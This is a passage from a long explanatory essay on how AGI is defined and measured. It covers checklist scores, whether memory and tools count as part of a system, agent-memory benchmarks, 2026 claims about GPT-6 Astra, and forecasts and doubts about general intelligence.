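The same reader complained that a large share of the problems came from published Advanced Placement exams from around 2014, which are probably in the training data of most models. Kearns describes this as a general weakness of AI tests. Researchers have also found that rephrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can shift a model's score considerably, although different names would not affect someone who understood the arithmetic.

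Hendrycks and co-authors can respond that they advise graders to reword questions, and that their definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. If an exam leaks, the definition still applies, because a task such as "solve a calculus problem" does not depend on any one problem.

These answers work well for the old exams, since a teacher can write a new calculus problem in minutes, but less well for famous films. Rewording a question about *Star Wars* leaves the plot in the training data, so the grader needs a film the model has never encountered. The flexibility also makes scores from different graders harder to compare, which favours the private, independently checked questions that DeepMind's framework calls for.

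### A standard that most people would fail

A common complaint about definitions of AGI is that they exclude most humans, who are supposed to be the standard example of general intelligence. This is obvious when a definition requires a machine to do anything that *any* human can do, because no one has ever had the combined abilities of the best physicist, novelist and surgeon.

*A Definition of AGI* tries to avoid this by taking a single well-educated adult as its standard. But a combination of abilities can be rare even when each one is common. The AGI score has 47 separately scored parts. If 95% of well-educated adults would get full marks on any given part, and results on different parts were independent, only about 9% would get full marks on all 47. Human abilities correlate, so the true proportion would be higher for the same pass rates, but some of the pass marks are much harder to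 reach than this example assumes.

Some people defend demanding definitions by arguing that most of what makes AGI important, such as scientific discovery, is beyond most people. A machine with the abilities of an average adult might change the world much less than one that could do original physics. That is a reason to track the more capable machine, but a different name for it would be clearer. If "human-level" means a level that hardly any human reaches, people may conclude that AI is far from matching them when it already outperforms them at most of the tasks.

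One proposed compromise requires a system to do every computer task as well as a median person with a month's training. This allows for skills that people have to learn, such as bookkeeping, but it sets a low bar for the hardest work, because a month is too short to become a competent lawyer. Allowing as much training as each job needs would fix that, but nobody can observe how well a typical person would do after training for hundreds of professions.

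A more practical remedy would be to give the AGI checklist to several hundred well-educated adults, since the published scores are only for two AI models. If the typical adult scored 90%, that would be a better-founded threshold than 100%. But a system with no memory storage could also score 90%, so the definition would need minimum scores for each component, and someone would have to decide whether a blind person should be able to meet all of them.

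## Do tools and external memory count as part of the system?

Testers using the AGI checklist must decide whether a machine may use outside aids, just as they would have to decide whether people taking it could take notes. This decision can determine the score for a whole component. GPT-5 scored 0% for long-term memory storage under rules that excluded outside aids, a result that was almost guaranteed because the model's weights do not change between conversations.

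### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI* requires graders to switch off external tools for its memory storage tasks and to test the system in a different session from the one in which it received the information. In one task, the system learns the ages, jobs and hobbies of several fictional people. After "48 hours' worth of experiences", it must identify the botanist. In another, it learns an invented cipher and later uses it to encrypt a message. A user might also ask the system to sign emails to a partner with "Love", and it should still do so a week later without a reminder.

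These rules are meant to exclude what Hendrycks and co-authors call *capability contortions*, in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another.

- *Long context in place of lasting memory.* A model's context is the text it can take in at once, which may be long enough for all the code in a large program. A developer can therefore paste last week's work into today's session. Hendrycks and co-authors object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for jobs that build up material over weeks.
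- *Search in place of recall.* Software can look up relevant documents and add them to the model's instructions. This hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of private experiences that it can update.

"A Definition of AGI" allows some added components. Its example of a real long-term memory is an adapter, a module that would keep adjusting the model's weights as the system gained experience.

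The ban on external tools gives internet search as an example but doesn't make clear whether it covers a memory feature built into a product. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's software continuously extracts information about users from their conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined real entries in this memory and found that, on average, 84% directly overlapped with the user's own text. A grader might give the system a point for remembering the email sign-off if they counted the memory feature as part of the system, but could not if they counted it as an external tool.

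### Which workarounds are allowed?

A critic on LessWrong agreed that search is a workaround but asked why written-out reasoning was not one too. A model that works through a logic problem in writing uses its skill with language to make up for a weakness in logic, which fits the description of a contortion. Yet Hendrycks and co-authors tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which it probably reasoned this way on some questions. The critic added that the amount of computation required cannot determine what counts as a workaround, since producing an ability by training a language model also takes a lot of computation.

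Hendrycks and co-authors allow reasoning but count reading a long context as a contortion, although the model does both without help. A defender of this distinction would therefore need a rule other than whether the model has help.

A better rule would forbid an aid only when it replaces the ability being tested. It would allow written reasoning, because working through a problem on paper is a way of reasoning, for people as well as machines. Much of the checklist fits this rule, but the current affairs questions don't. They are supposed to test general knowledge, yet graders leave search on, so a system can earn the point by looking up who the president is. The rule also doesn't settle whether a file of notes replaces memory or is a kind of memory.

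The critic also argues that the test would fail an AI made of four parts that are stupid separately and intelligent together. The example is based on the Tines, animals in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Each Tine is only about as intelligent as a wolf, but a pack of four or five can exchange thoughts by sound and become a single person. Such an AI would not necessarily fail, because graders could treat the whole pack as the system and leave its parts connected. But someone could then also treat a language model and its note-keeping software as one system.

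The critic also found it unclear whether the paper claims that all AGIs would score 100% or only that some would. If all of them must, a single general system that scored lower would refute the claim. If only some would, people could live with obvious AGIs for a century without any of them scoring 100%. A third reading, that anything scoring 100% is an AGI but lower-scoring systems may be too, is easier to defend. On that reading, GPT-5's zero for memory wouldn't show that it falls short of AGI. However, the paper presents the score as a definition, which implies that an AGI must reach 100%.

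### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, by contrast, want to test a system with its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system. Results for the model alone would also poorly predict how the product performs. Their list of abilities includes tool use, so a general ban on tools would exclude something they want to measure.

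Those who count tools as part of the system admit that this makes the intelligence attributed to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, its score reflects how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues would consider such cases test by test. Their rule that people get the same tools as the system makes the comparison fair but sometimes uninformative, because most people can answer most history questions if they can look up the answers.

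### A person with a notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask where a mind ends by comparing two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

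"The Extended Mind" argues that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking were it to happen inside. Its example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by a quarter turn on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same rotation, few people would deny that it was part of the player's thinking.

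Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource such as a notebook can count as part of a person's mind if it is reliably available when needed. One objection is that a notebook can get lost, and that the real mind is whatever a person always has with them. But brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk. If reliable availability is the standard, there is a good case for counting a file of notes that software loads at the start of every session as part of an AI system, and a much weaker case for counting a web page it finds once.

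This supports DeepMind's position, but a test without notes can still be useful. Clark and Chalmers grant that the abilities a person can take anywhere are "of interest in [their] own right". A hospital choosing a carer for Otto would want to know what he can do both with and without his notebook.

### Reynolds's tests of memory and aids

Reynolds, who proposed unequal weights for the AGI score, also objects to testing a system only once. A system might do well today because the relevant text is still in its context, and fail tomorrow. Reynolds's retention test therefore has a delay:

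1. Testers teach the system an item, such as a fact or a procedure, and test it immediately.
2. They test it again after 24, 72 and 168 hours, each time in a fresh session with no tools and no text from earlier sessions.
3. They divide each later score by the first one, count any result above 1 as 1, and average over all delays and items.

As a formula:

retention = average of min(1, later score ÷ first score)

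Suppose testers teach a system a cipher and a short story.

| Item | First score | 24 hours | 72 hours | 168 hours | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.75 |
| Story | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5 |

The system's overall retention is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or about 0.63. As a rough guide, Reynolds suggests that people might typically retain 85% after a day and 70% after a week.

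The formula measures how much a system keeps, not how much it learns, so a system that scored 0.2 on the cipher at first and 0.2 a week later would have perfect retention. Reynolds's screening is also a problem, because it drops any item with a "baseline" score below 0.1 or above 0.95. If "baseline" means the score before teaching, the screening removes every invented fact, because the system cannot know it yet. If it means the score after teaching, the screening removes everything the system learned perfectly. Applying the upper limit before teaching and the lower limit afterwards would solve this.

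Under these rules, a model with fixed weights will score about zero on invented facts. Reynolds's second test is more informative about such systems because it compares three conditions: full aids, degraded aids and no aids. To degrade the aids, testers might corrupt or remove 30% of the entries in a search database, or cut the context to 20% of its maximum length. Reynolds gives two invented examples:

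| | Full aids | Degraded aids | No aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Contortion | 80% | 45% | 20% |

In *compensation*, the aid extends an ability that the system already has, so each step in reducing the aid lowers performance by less than 20 percentage points. In *contortion*, the aid substitutes for a missing ability, and performance falls by more than 30 points at the first step or almost to zero at the second. Reynolds would base a system's score on its results with degraded or minimal aids.

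By that rule, Otto's memory for addresses is a contortion, because it fails without the notebook. Clark and Chalmers could answer that Inga's would also fail if someone removed the relevant part of her brain. Removing an aid shows how much a system depends on it, which is useful to know if the aid might fail. It doesn't show whether the aid is part of the system, because testers have to decide what counts as an aid before they can remove it.

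Reynolds's account of stability includes two other measures. The first tests whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the ten components survives a change in conditions. Since the pattern would look the same if every score halved, Reynolds also reports the change in the average. The second tests whether the system makes fewer mistakes as it receives feedback over several attempts. All the thresholds and example results are illustrative, and Reynolds wants data from many models before anyone uses them in regulation.

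### How well do agents remember?

Most agents that remember past sessions store those memories in files outside the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, finds several designs. OpenAI's Codex uses an agent to organise its memories, Google's Gemini CLI asks the user to approve changes suggested by a background process, and Anthropic's Claude Code keeps text files of facts about each project. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) finds that agents built for everyday use generally keep information from one task to the next, while those built for benchmark tests keep none. A benchmark score may therefore come from a system with less memory than the one people use.

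External notes can work well as memory. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated days of conversation, each with about as many words as an American reads or hears in a day. The model's weights stayed fixed, but each night it rewrote its notes from the day's transcript, under a size limit that forced it to leave out most of the text. After the tenth night, it correctly answered 76% of questions about the conversations, compared with 14% when the software simply kept the most recent text that fitted. Recall showed no downward trend for conversations up to ten nights old.

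Hendrycks and co-authors specify their delays as hours' worth of experiences, so simulated days like these would probably meet that requirement. If they also allowed notes, a system like Zou's would have a good chance of scoring above zero for memory storage. It might not get full marks, because the tasks also involve faces, voices and diagrams, and some pass marks are high. Recalling a list of words, for example, requires at least 90% accuracy.

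False records could also mislead Zou's agent. Clark and Chalmers imagine a similar case, in which a twin of Otto goes to the wrong place because his notebook gives the wrong street. When Zou altered 40% of the messages in the transcripts, mostly by inserting plausible but false details, the agent often recorded these as facts, and its recall fell from 76% to 60%. Obviously irrelevant passages from *Moby-Dick*, however, had no consistent effect, because the model recognised that they did not belong and left them out.

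Recalling a fact when asked is easier than using it at the right moment. An assistant might know that a user is vegetarian and still recommend a steakhouse. *MemUse* (2026) found that giving three models more memory capacity changed their scores on direct questions by about 33 points but changed their unprompted use of the same kind of information by at most 8. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, had the right fact in their context but failed to act on it about half the time. Zou's agent did somewhat better with facts that users had only implied, such as having just 15 minutes free at a time. It acted on 64% of them in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53% in different ones, compared with 8% when it had only recent text.

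Models also score lower on tests in which later work depends on earlier sessions. *MemoryArena* (2026) includes planning and web tasks of this kind. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models that were nearly perfect on a test of recalling long conversations scored 40% to 60% on *MemoryArena*.

Memory should also help a system improve with experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compared systems with versions of themselves that retained nothing between tasks, and the best system gained only 25.4% on a normalised scale. On most tasks, keeping earlier material in the context, a workaround that Hendrycks and co-authors criticise, worked better than specially designed memory software. The comparison did not include systems that adjust their own weights.

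*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These results are hard to interpret as measures of memory, since an agent may fail a level because the work is difficult.

A matched comparison can separate the two explanations. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gives an agent the same coding task twice, with the same tools and budget, and changes only its memory. *PAST-Bench* (2026) also runs agents with their saved memory on and off. Codex and Claude Code, both running MiniMax-M2.7, did better with memory on in all four abilities tested.

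## What do the definitions say about the models of late 2026, and how far do forecasts depend on them?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some people had announced that it was an AGI, others that it was barely one, and others that nobody had enough evidence to call it one, though they were mostly looking at the same test results.

### The claims about Astra

On the day of the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". When one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and was now more a matter of mission and spirit, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). He was just as vague in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra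 and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This predicts how people will use the term, and it could come true even if they don't agree on what the term means.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That gave Huang an interest in the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

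Huang's earlier statements are a better reason for doubt. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, recalls that in 2024 Huang expected AGI within five years if it meant passing almost every exam designed for people. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he said on a podcast that "we've achieved AGI", this time under a definition that involved building a billion-dollar company. An arrival in September is consistent with that claim only if the definition had changed, and Huang didn't give a definition in September.

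Accounts differ on whether Brockman was using a definition of AGI. The Next Web believes he was using the one in OpenAI's charter, which it paraphrases as systems generally smarter than humans, though the charter refers to economically valuable work. The AGI Society found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either man's statement.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Marcus had been more generous on launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games, an approach he has long recommended. But he suspected that it would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He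 also said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. People can check these last two claims without agreeing on what AGI is.

Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't. Huxiu's article suggests that it does, because the controversy would disappear once a system crossed the threshold. But biologists know a great deal about viruses and still disagree about whether they are alive.

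### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, assessed Astra against the tests researchers have proposed for AGI over the years. Much of the evidence came from newer benchmarks that nobody had designed to determine whether a system is AGI.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
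| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed computer commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office procedures | 41.4% |

吴 reads such figures as showing that Astra does extremely well when the rules are clear and a computer can check the answer, but often fails when a job is long and its goal is vague. That matches what Marcus expected. This reading is plausible, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish it, because 41.4% on one test may be harder to get than 72.6% on another. It would help to know how an ordinary office worker does on AutomationBench.

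For two of the classic tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society had to rely on earlier GPT models. Results from an older model are reasonable but not conclusive evidence about a newer one, because a developer could train the newer model to admit that it is an AI, and it would then lose Turing's game. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain through its design. Engineers cannot explain in detail how a large neural network produces most of its answers, so a system might pass because its designers know little about how it works rather than because it is creative.

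The Society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. A model alone cannot take the coffee test, for example, because the test needs a robot.

Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. The Society uses this case to warn against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. Astra's part also bears on Marcus's bet, because one of the ten tasks is to translate mathematical proofs into checkable form. One proof might not satisfy the judges, but it makes it harder to argue that AI has made no progress on the list.

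### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the most carefully argued case for AGI in a comment in *Nature*, seven months before Astra. All four work at the University of California San Diego, and Erika Johnson summarises their argument for the university.

They begin by removing requirements that no human meets. General intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual has either. Nor does it require a human kind of mind, a body that can move, or abilities beyond those of people. What remains is breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They then look for evidence in three tiers:

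1. *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people.
2. *Expert level*: gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

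Chen and his co-authors judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third, since hardly any people reach it. They concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." They added that companies often demand perfect reliability or instant learning because these are profitable, although a person needs neither to be considered intelligent.

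This is a strong reply to anyone whose definition would exclude most people. It also helps answer the objection that current models lack lasting memory, their best-known gap, since Henry Molaison did well on intelligence tests despite a similar one.

The weaker step is the claim that expert results are the same kind of evidence for machines as for people. A gold medal in mathematics suggests that a teenager has many other ordinary abilities, but GPT-5's uneven results on the AGI checklist show that the same inference is unsafe for a machine. A machine's expert results are therefore good evidence of the abilities tested, but much poorer evidence of untested ones.

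Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a version of this objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accept that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but deny that doing well is sufficient for general intelligence. They compare language models with pigeons that researchers trained to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly about people.

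Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, whereas the models usually gave a confident answer, even when the material was explicitly uncertain. Chen and his co-authors don't require a humanlike mind, so they could dismiss a mere difference in reasoning, but the overconfidence is harder to dismiss because it leads to worse decisions.

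Other parts of the reply are out of date or were already weak when it was written. It plays down AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of existing techniques, applied to sometimes obscure problems, but Navier–Stokes is not obscure. The automation studies it cites are from 2023, when the models were much less capable. It treats economic definitions as a recent departure from what AGI used to mean, although Mark Gubrud's original 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military operations.

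A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The two phrases ought to mean the same thing when applied to a machine, but in practice the second carries expectations about jobs, profits and sometimes superintelligence. Someone could accept the whole argument about general intelligence without sharing those expectations.

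Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date earlier still. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived with language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to master all the others. Human minds work differently, since people who lose language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in these models.

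Two pioneers of the field disagreed with him in the same article. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel's first complaint is an odd objection to human-level intelligence, because a machine that could do everything he does, only faster, would have at least that level of intelligence.

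At the opposite extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) holds that AGI is impossible. Some argue that AGI is possible because brains are physical systems and a computer can in principle do whatever a physical system does. The essay replies that this argument establishes nothing, and that recent audits of benchmarks undermine the evidence from rising scores. Even if both replies are right, they only remove reasons for thinking AGI possible. The case for impossibility depends on the separate arguments in the same authors' earlier book.

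### A verdict for each definition

The table applies the main definitions to the best models of late 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | AGI | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did real people |
| Breadth and depth (Chen and co-authors) | AGI | Expert results in several fields |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Nobody has tested the models on most paid work |
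| DeepMind's levels | Emerging AGI at least, perhaps Competent AGI | There is no agreed list of tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not AGI as of September | Passing takes eight, and Marcus knew of none |
| Universal intelligence | No verdict | The measure has no threshold |
| Learning every human skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | The tests cover learning over minutes, not years |
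| AGI score | Not AGI | Without notes or changing weights, 90% is the maximum |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Unknown | Nobody has published a full profile of a real model |
| Sensing, internal state, memory and motivation | Depends on the reading | "Memory" and "motivation" each have several meanings |

Among performance definitions, the charter's is the hardest to apply because it requires a high degree of autonomy without specifying how reliable the system must be. Huxiu's article reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer would probably want a higher rate than either. The article also describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. One failed shop proves little, and many human shopkeepers lose money at first,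 but it shows why success at separate tasks doesn't guarantee success at a job.

Definitions based on learning give the models a better result on short tasks. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, in a comment on OpenAI's launch page, praised how efficiently Astra learns to solve new game environments. Other models have since come close to full marks on the same games. But his colleague Mike Knoop, an ARC Prize co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the games measure only reasoning about new problems and adaptive efficiency. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the "G" stands for "general".

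Astra invents a useful shorthand for each game but loses it when the game ends. Software can save the notes, so whether Astra is judged capable of lasting learning depends largely on whether the notes count as part of the system.

The AGI score also depends on whether graders allow notes. A model with fixed weights can get at most 90% without them. With notes, it could get some of the other ten points, but someone would have to grade it to find out how many.

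Forrester, a consultancy, has its own checklist and reaches the opposite verdict. In 2025 it defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It now considers Astra a "competent" AGI, the first of four stages. But it describes that stage as effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system can reach it without working autonomously or across domains, both of which Forrester's definition requires.

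### Forecasts of different things

The choice of definition affects forecasts at least as much as it affects verdicts on existing models.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | February 2028 |
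| Adam Khoja, 2025 | An AGI score of at least 95% | End of 2028 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, since many of its respondents' expectations predate the models discussed here. Its two definitions are hardly different, though *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap of about 70 years between the survey's two dates to the choice of definition alone. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to take over every occupation. Respondents who accepted that reasoning would have given nearly the same date twice. It therefore seems that a change of wording can shift a forecast by decades even when it barely changes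 the event being forecast, perhaps because people think of nurses and judges when they read "every occupation" but not when they read "every task".

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has separate questions on weak and strong versions of AGI. The weak version combines a typed Turing test with tests of language, school mathematics and an old video game. The strong version requires a longer Turing test with pictures and sound, tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a model car. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics should give the two questions very different dates. Both questions require a single system to meet every condition, so each forecast depends on whichever condition takes longest to meet.

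The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) set a high standard in another way, by requiring AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that did so in 99 occupations out of 100 would not meet it. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra, and the medians are conditional on the milestone being reached this century. If a forecaster puts the chance of that at 80%, a median of 2050 means only a 40% chance by 2050, so her overall 50% date would be later.

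### "AGI's Last Bottlenecks"

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) bases its forecast on a definition precise enough to give AI systems a numerical score. It estimates a 50% chance that an AI system will reach an AGI score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The score comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote. That paper's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, contributed substantially to drafting the forecast essay. The essay cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that AGI is about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott are more optimistic because they think AI was already halfway there and most of the remaining work needs ordinary research and engineering rather than breakthroughs.

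The published scores make it possible to work out what this forecast requires. GPT-5 was missing 43 of the 100 points, and a system with 95 may miss only five. Five of the ten components would each prevent this if they stayed at GPT-5's level:

- long-term memory storage, where it missed ten points
- speed, where it missed seven
- working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, where it missed six each

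So a new model could become far better at reasoning and still fall short. It needs at least half of the points for memory storage. Getting them would require either models that keep learning after release, which would be a considerable change in how these systems work, or graders who accept some form of saved notes. "Halfway" is a little misleading, since the last points may be much harder to get than the first. The paper's definition requires 100%, so a score of 95% would not be AGI.

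Khoja later wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in the forecast. As of August 2026, no newer model had an official score to check the forecast against.

### Disagreement about the world and about the word

Khoja's date is about two decades earlier than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but the forecasts may be compatible, because a system could score 95% on a checklist of general abilities and still be a worse tax lawyer than the top 10% of tax lawyers. Khoja and the panel would have to answer the same question to show whether they disagree.

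When forecasters answer the same question, their medians can be close. Those of the Institute's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. But medians hide differences within each group, and a single forecast can also be very uncertain. The forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A change of question cannot explain that 20-year range, though respondents may still have read the question in different ways.

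Even a small change in the standard can move a forecast date. Astra's 12 hours at 50% reliability are about ten times its 70 minutes at 80%. If both figures doubled every six months, the second would take about 20 months to reach 12 hours. Two forecasters who expected the same technical progress would then give dates about 20 months apart if one required 50% reliability and the other 80%.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that an AGI timeline has no formal meaning unless it specifies a distribution of tasks, which sets the tasks that count and how much weight each one has. This requirement may be too strict for ordinary conversation, where people often understand each other well enough, but it is good advice for anyone comparing two forecast dates.

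Some disagreements remain even when everyone agrees on the question. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* identifies an important one, whether AI can learn to handle long, ill-defined tasks with no easily checked answer. If it cannot, it may remain a much improved tool. Another is how long investment and the number of researchers can keep growing exponentially. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, expects this growth to hit bottlenecks around 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows considerably. It adds that AI could transform research and industry whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

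Financial markets offer evidence that doesn't depend on the term "AGI". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, discusses interest rates as a check on whether investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which should push rates up. Rates don't show whether Astra is an AGI, because an investor might agree with Huang's use of the term and still expect the economy to grow at its usual pace.

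## Is there one thing to define?

Anyone who proposes a test for AGI or predicts when it will arrive assumes that the term refers to something. Some critics deny that minds have a property called general intelligence. Others think a system can be general only relative to a chosen set of tasks, or that the term does harm whether or not it refers to anything.

### Does general intelligence exist?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) gives the example of choosing a restaurant. Someone who returns to an old favourite gets a good meal but learns nothing, while trying a new place may lead to a bad meal or a better one. Gopnik thinks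 children tend to explore and adults tend to exploit what they know, and that the focus and planning that make adults effective also narrow their search.

In one of her experiments, people chose which blocks to put on a machine. Some blocks earned a reward, while those with a certain pair of features, such as being both black and striped, led to a loss. After a single loss, adults tended to assume that, say, all black blocks led to losses, so they avoided them and never found out that black spotted blocks earned a reward. Preschool children kept trying everything and learned the rule.

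This is good evidence of a trade-off, but Gopnik also reports that adults almost always beat children at laboratory tasks, which suggests that many abilities improve together. The trade-off may also constrain machines less than people. The Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission Versus Truth* summarises her view that humans explore in childhood, gather resources in adulthood, and care and teach in old age. Honeybees instead divide the work between scouts and workers, and an engineer could similarly run one copy of a model to explore and another to exploit.

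The strong general factor in AI models' test scores does not necessarily refute Gopnik. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores among leading models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. But a group can show such correlations even if every member faces trade-offs. Households that spend more on food tend to spend more on holidays too, because they have more money, although each household still has to choose between the two. Newer models likewise tend to have more computing power and data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adds that many of the tests may measure the same thing.

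Yann LeCun has a different reason for denying that general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he dismissed the idea on a podcast because he thinks people are specialised without noticing it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, uses the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. Carlsen seems brilliant only compared with other people, who are all bad at chess by a computer's standard.

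Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment. He argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

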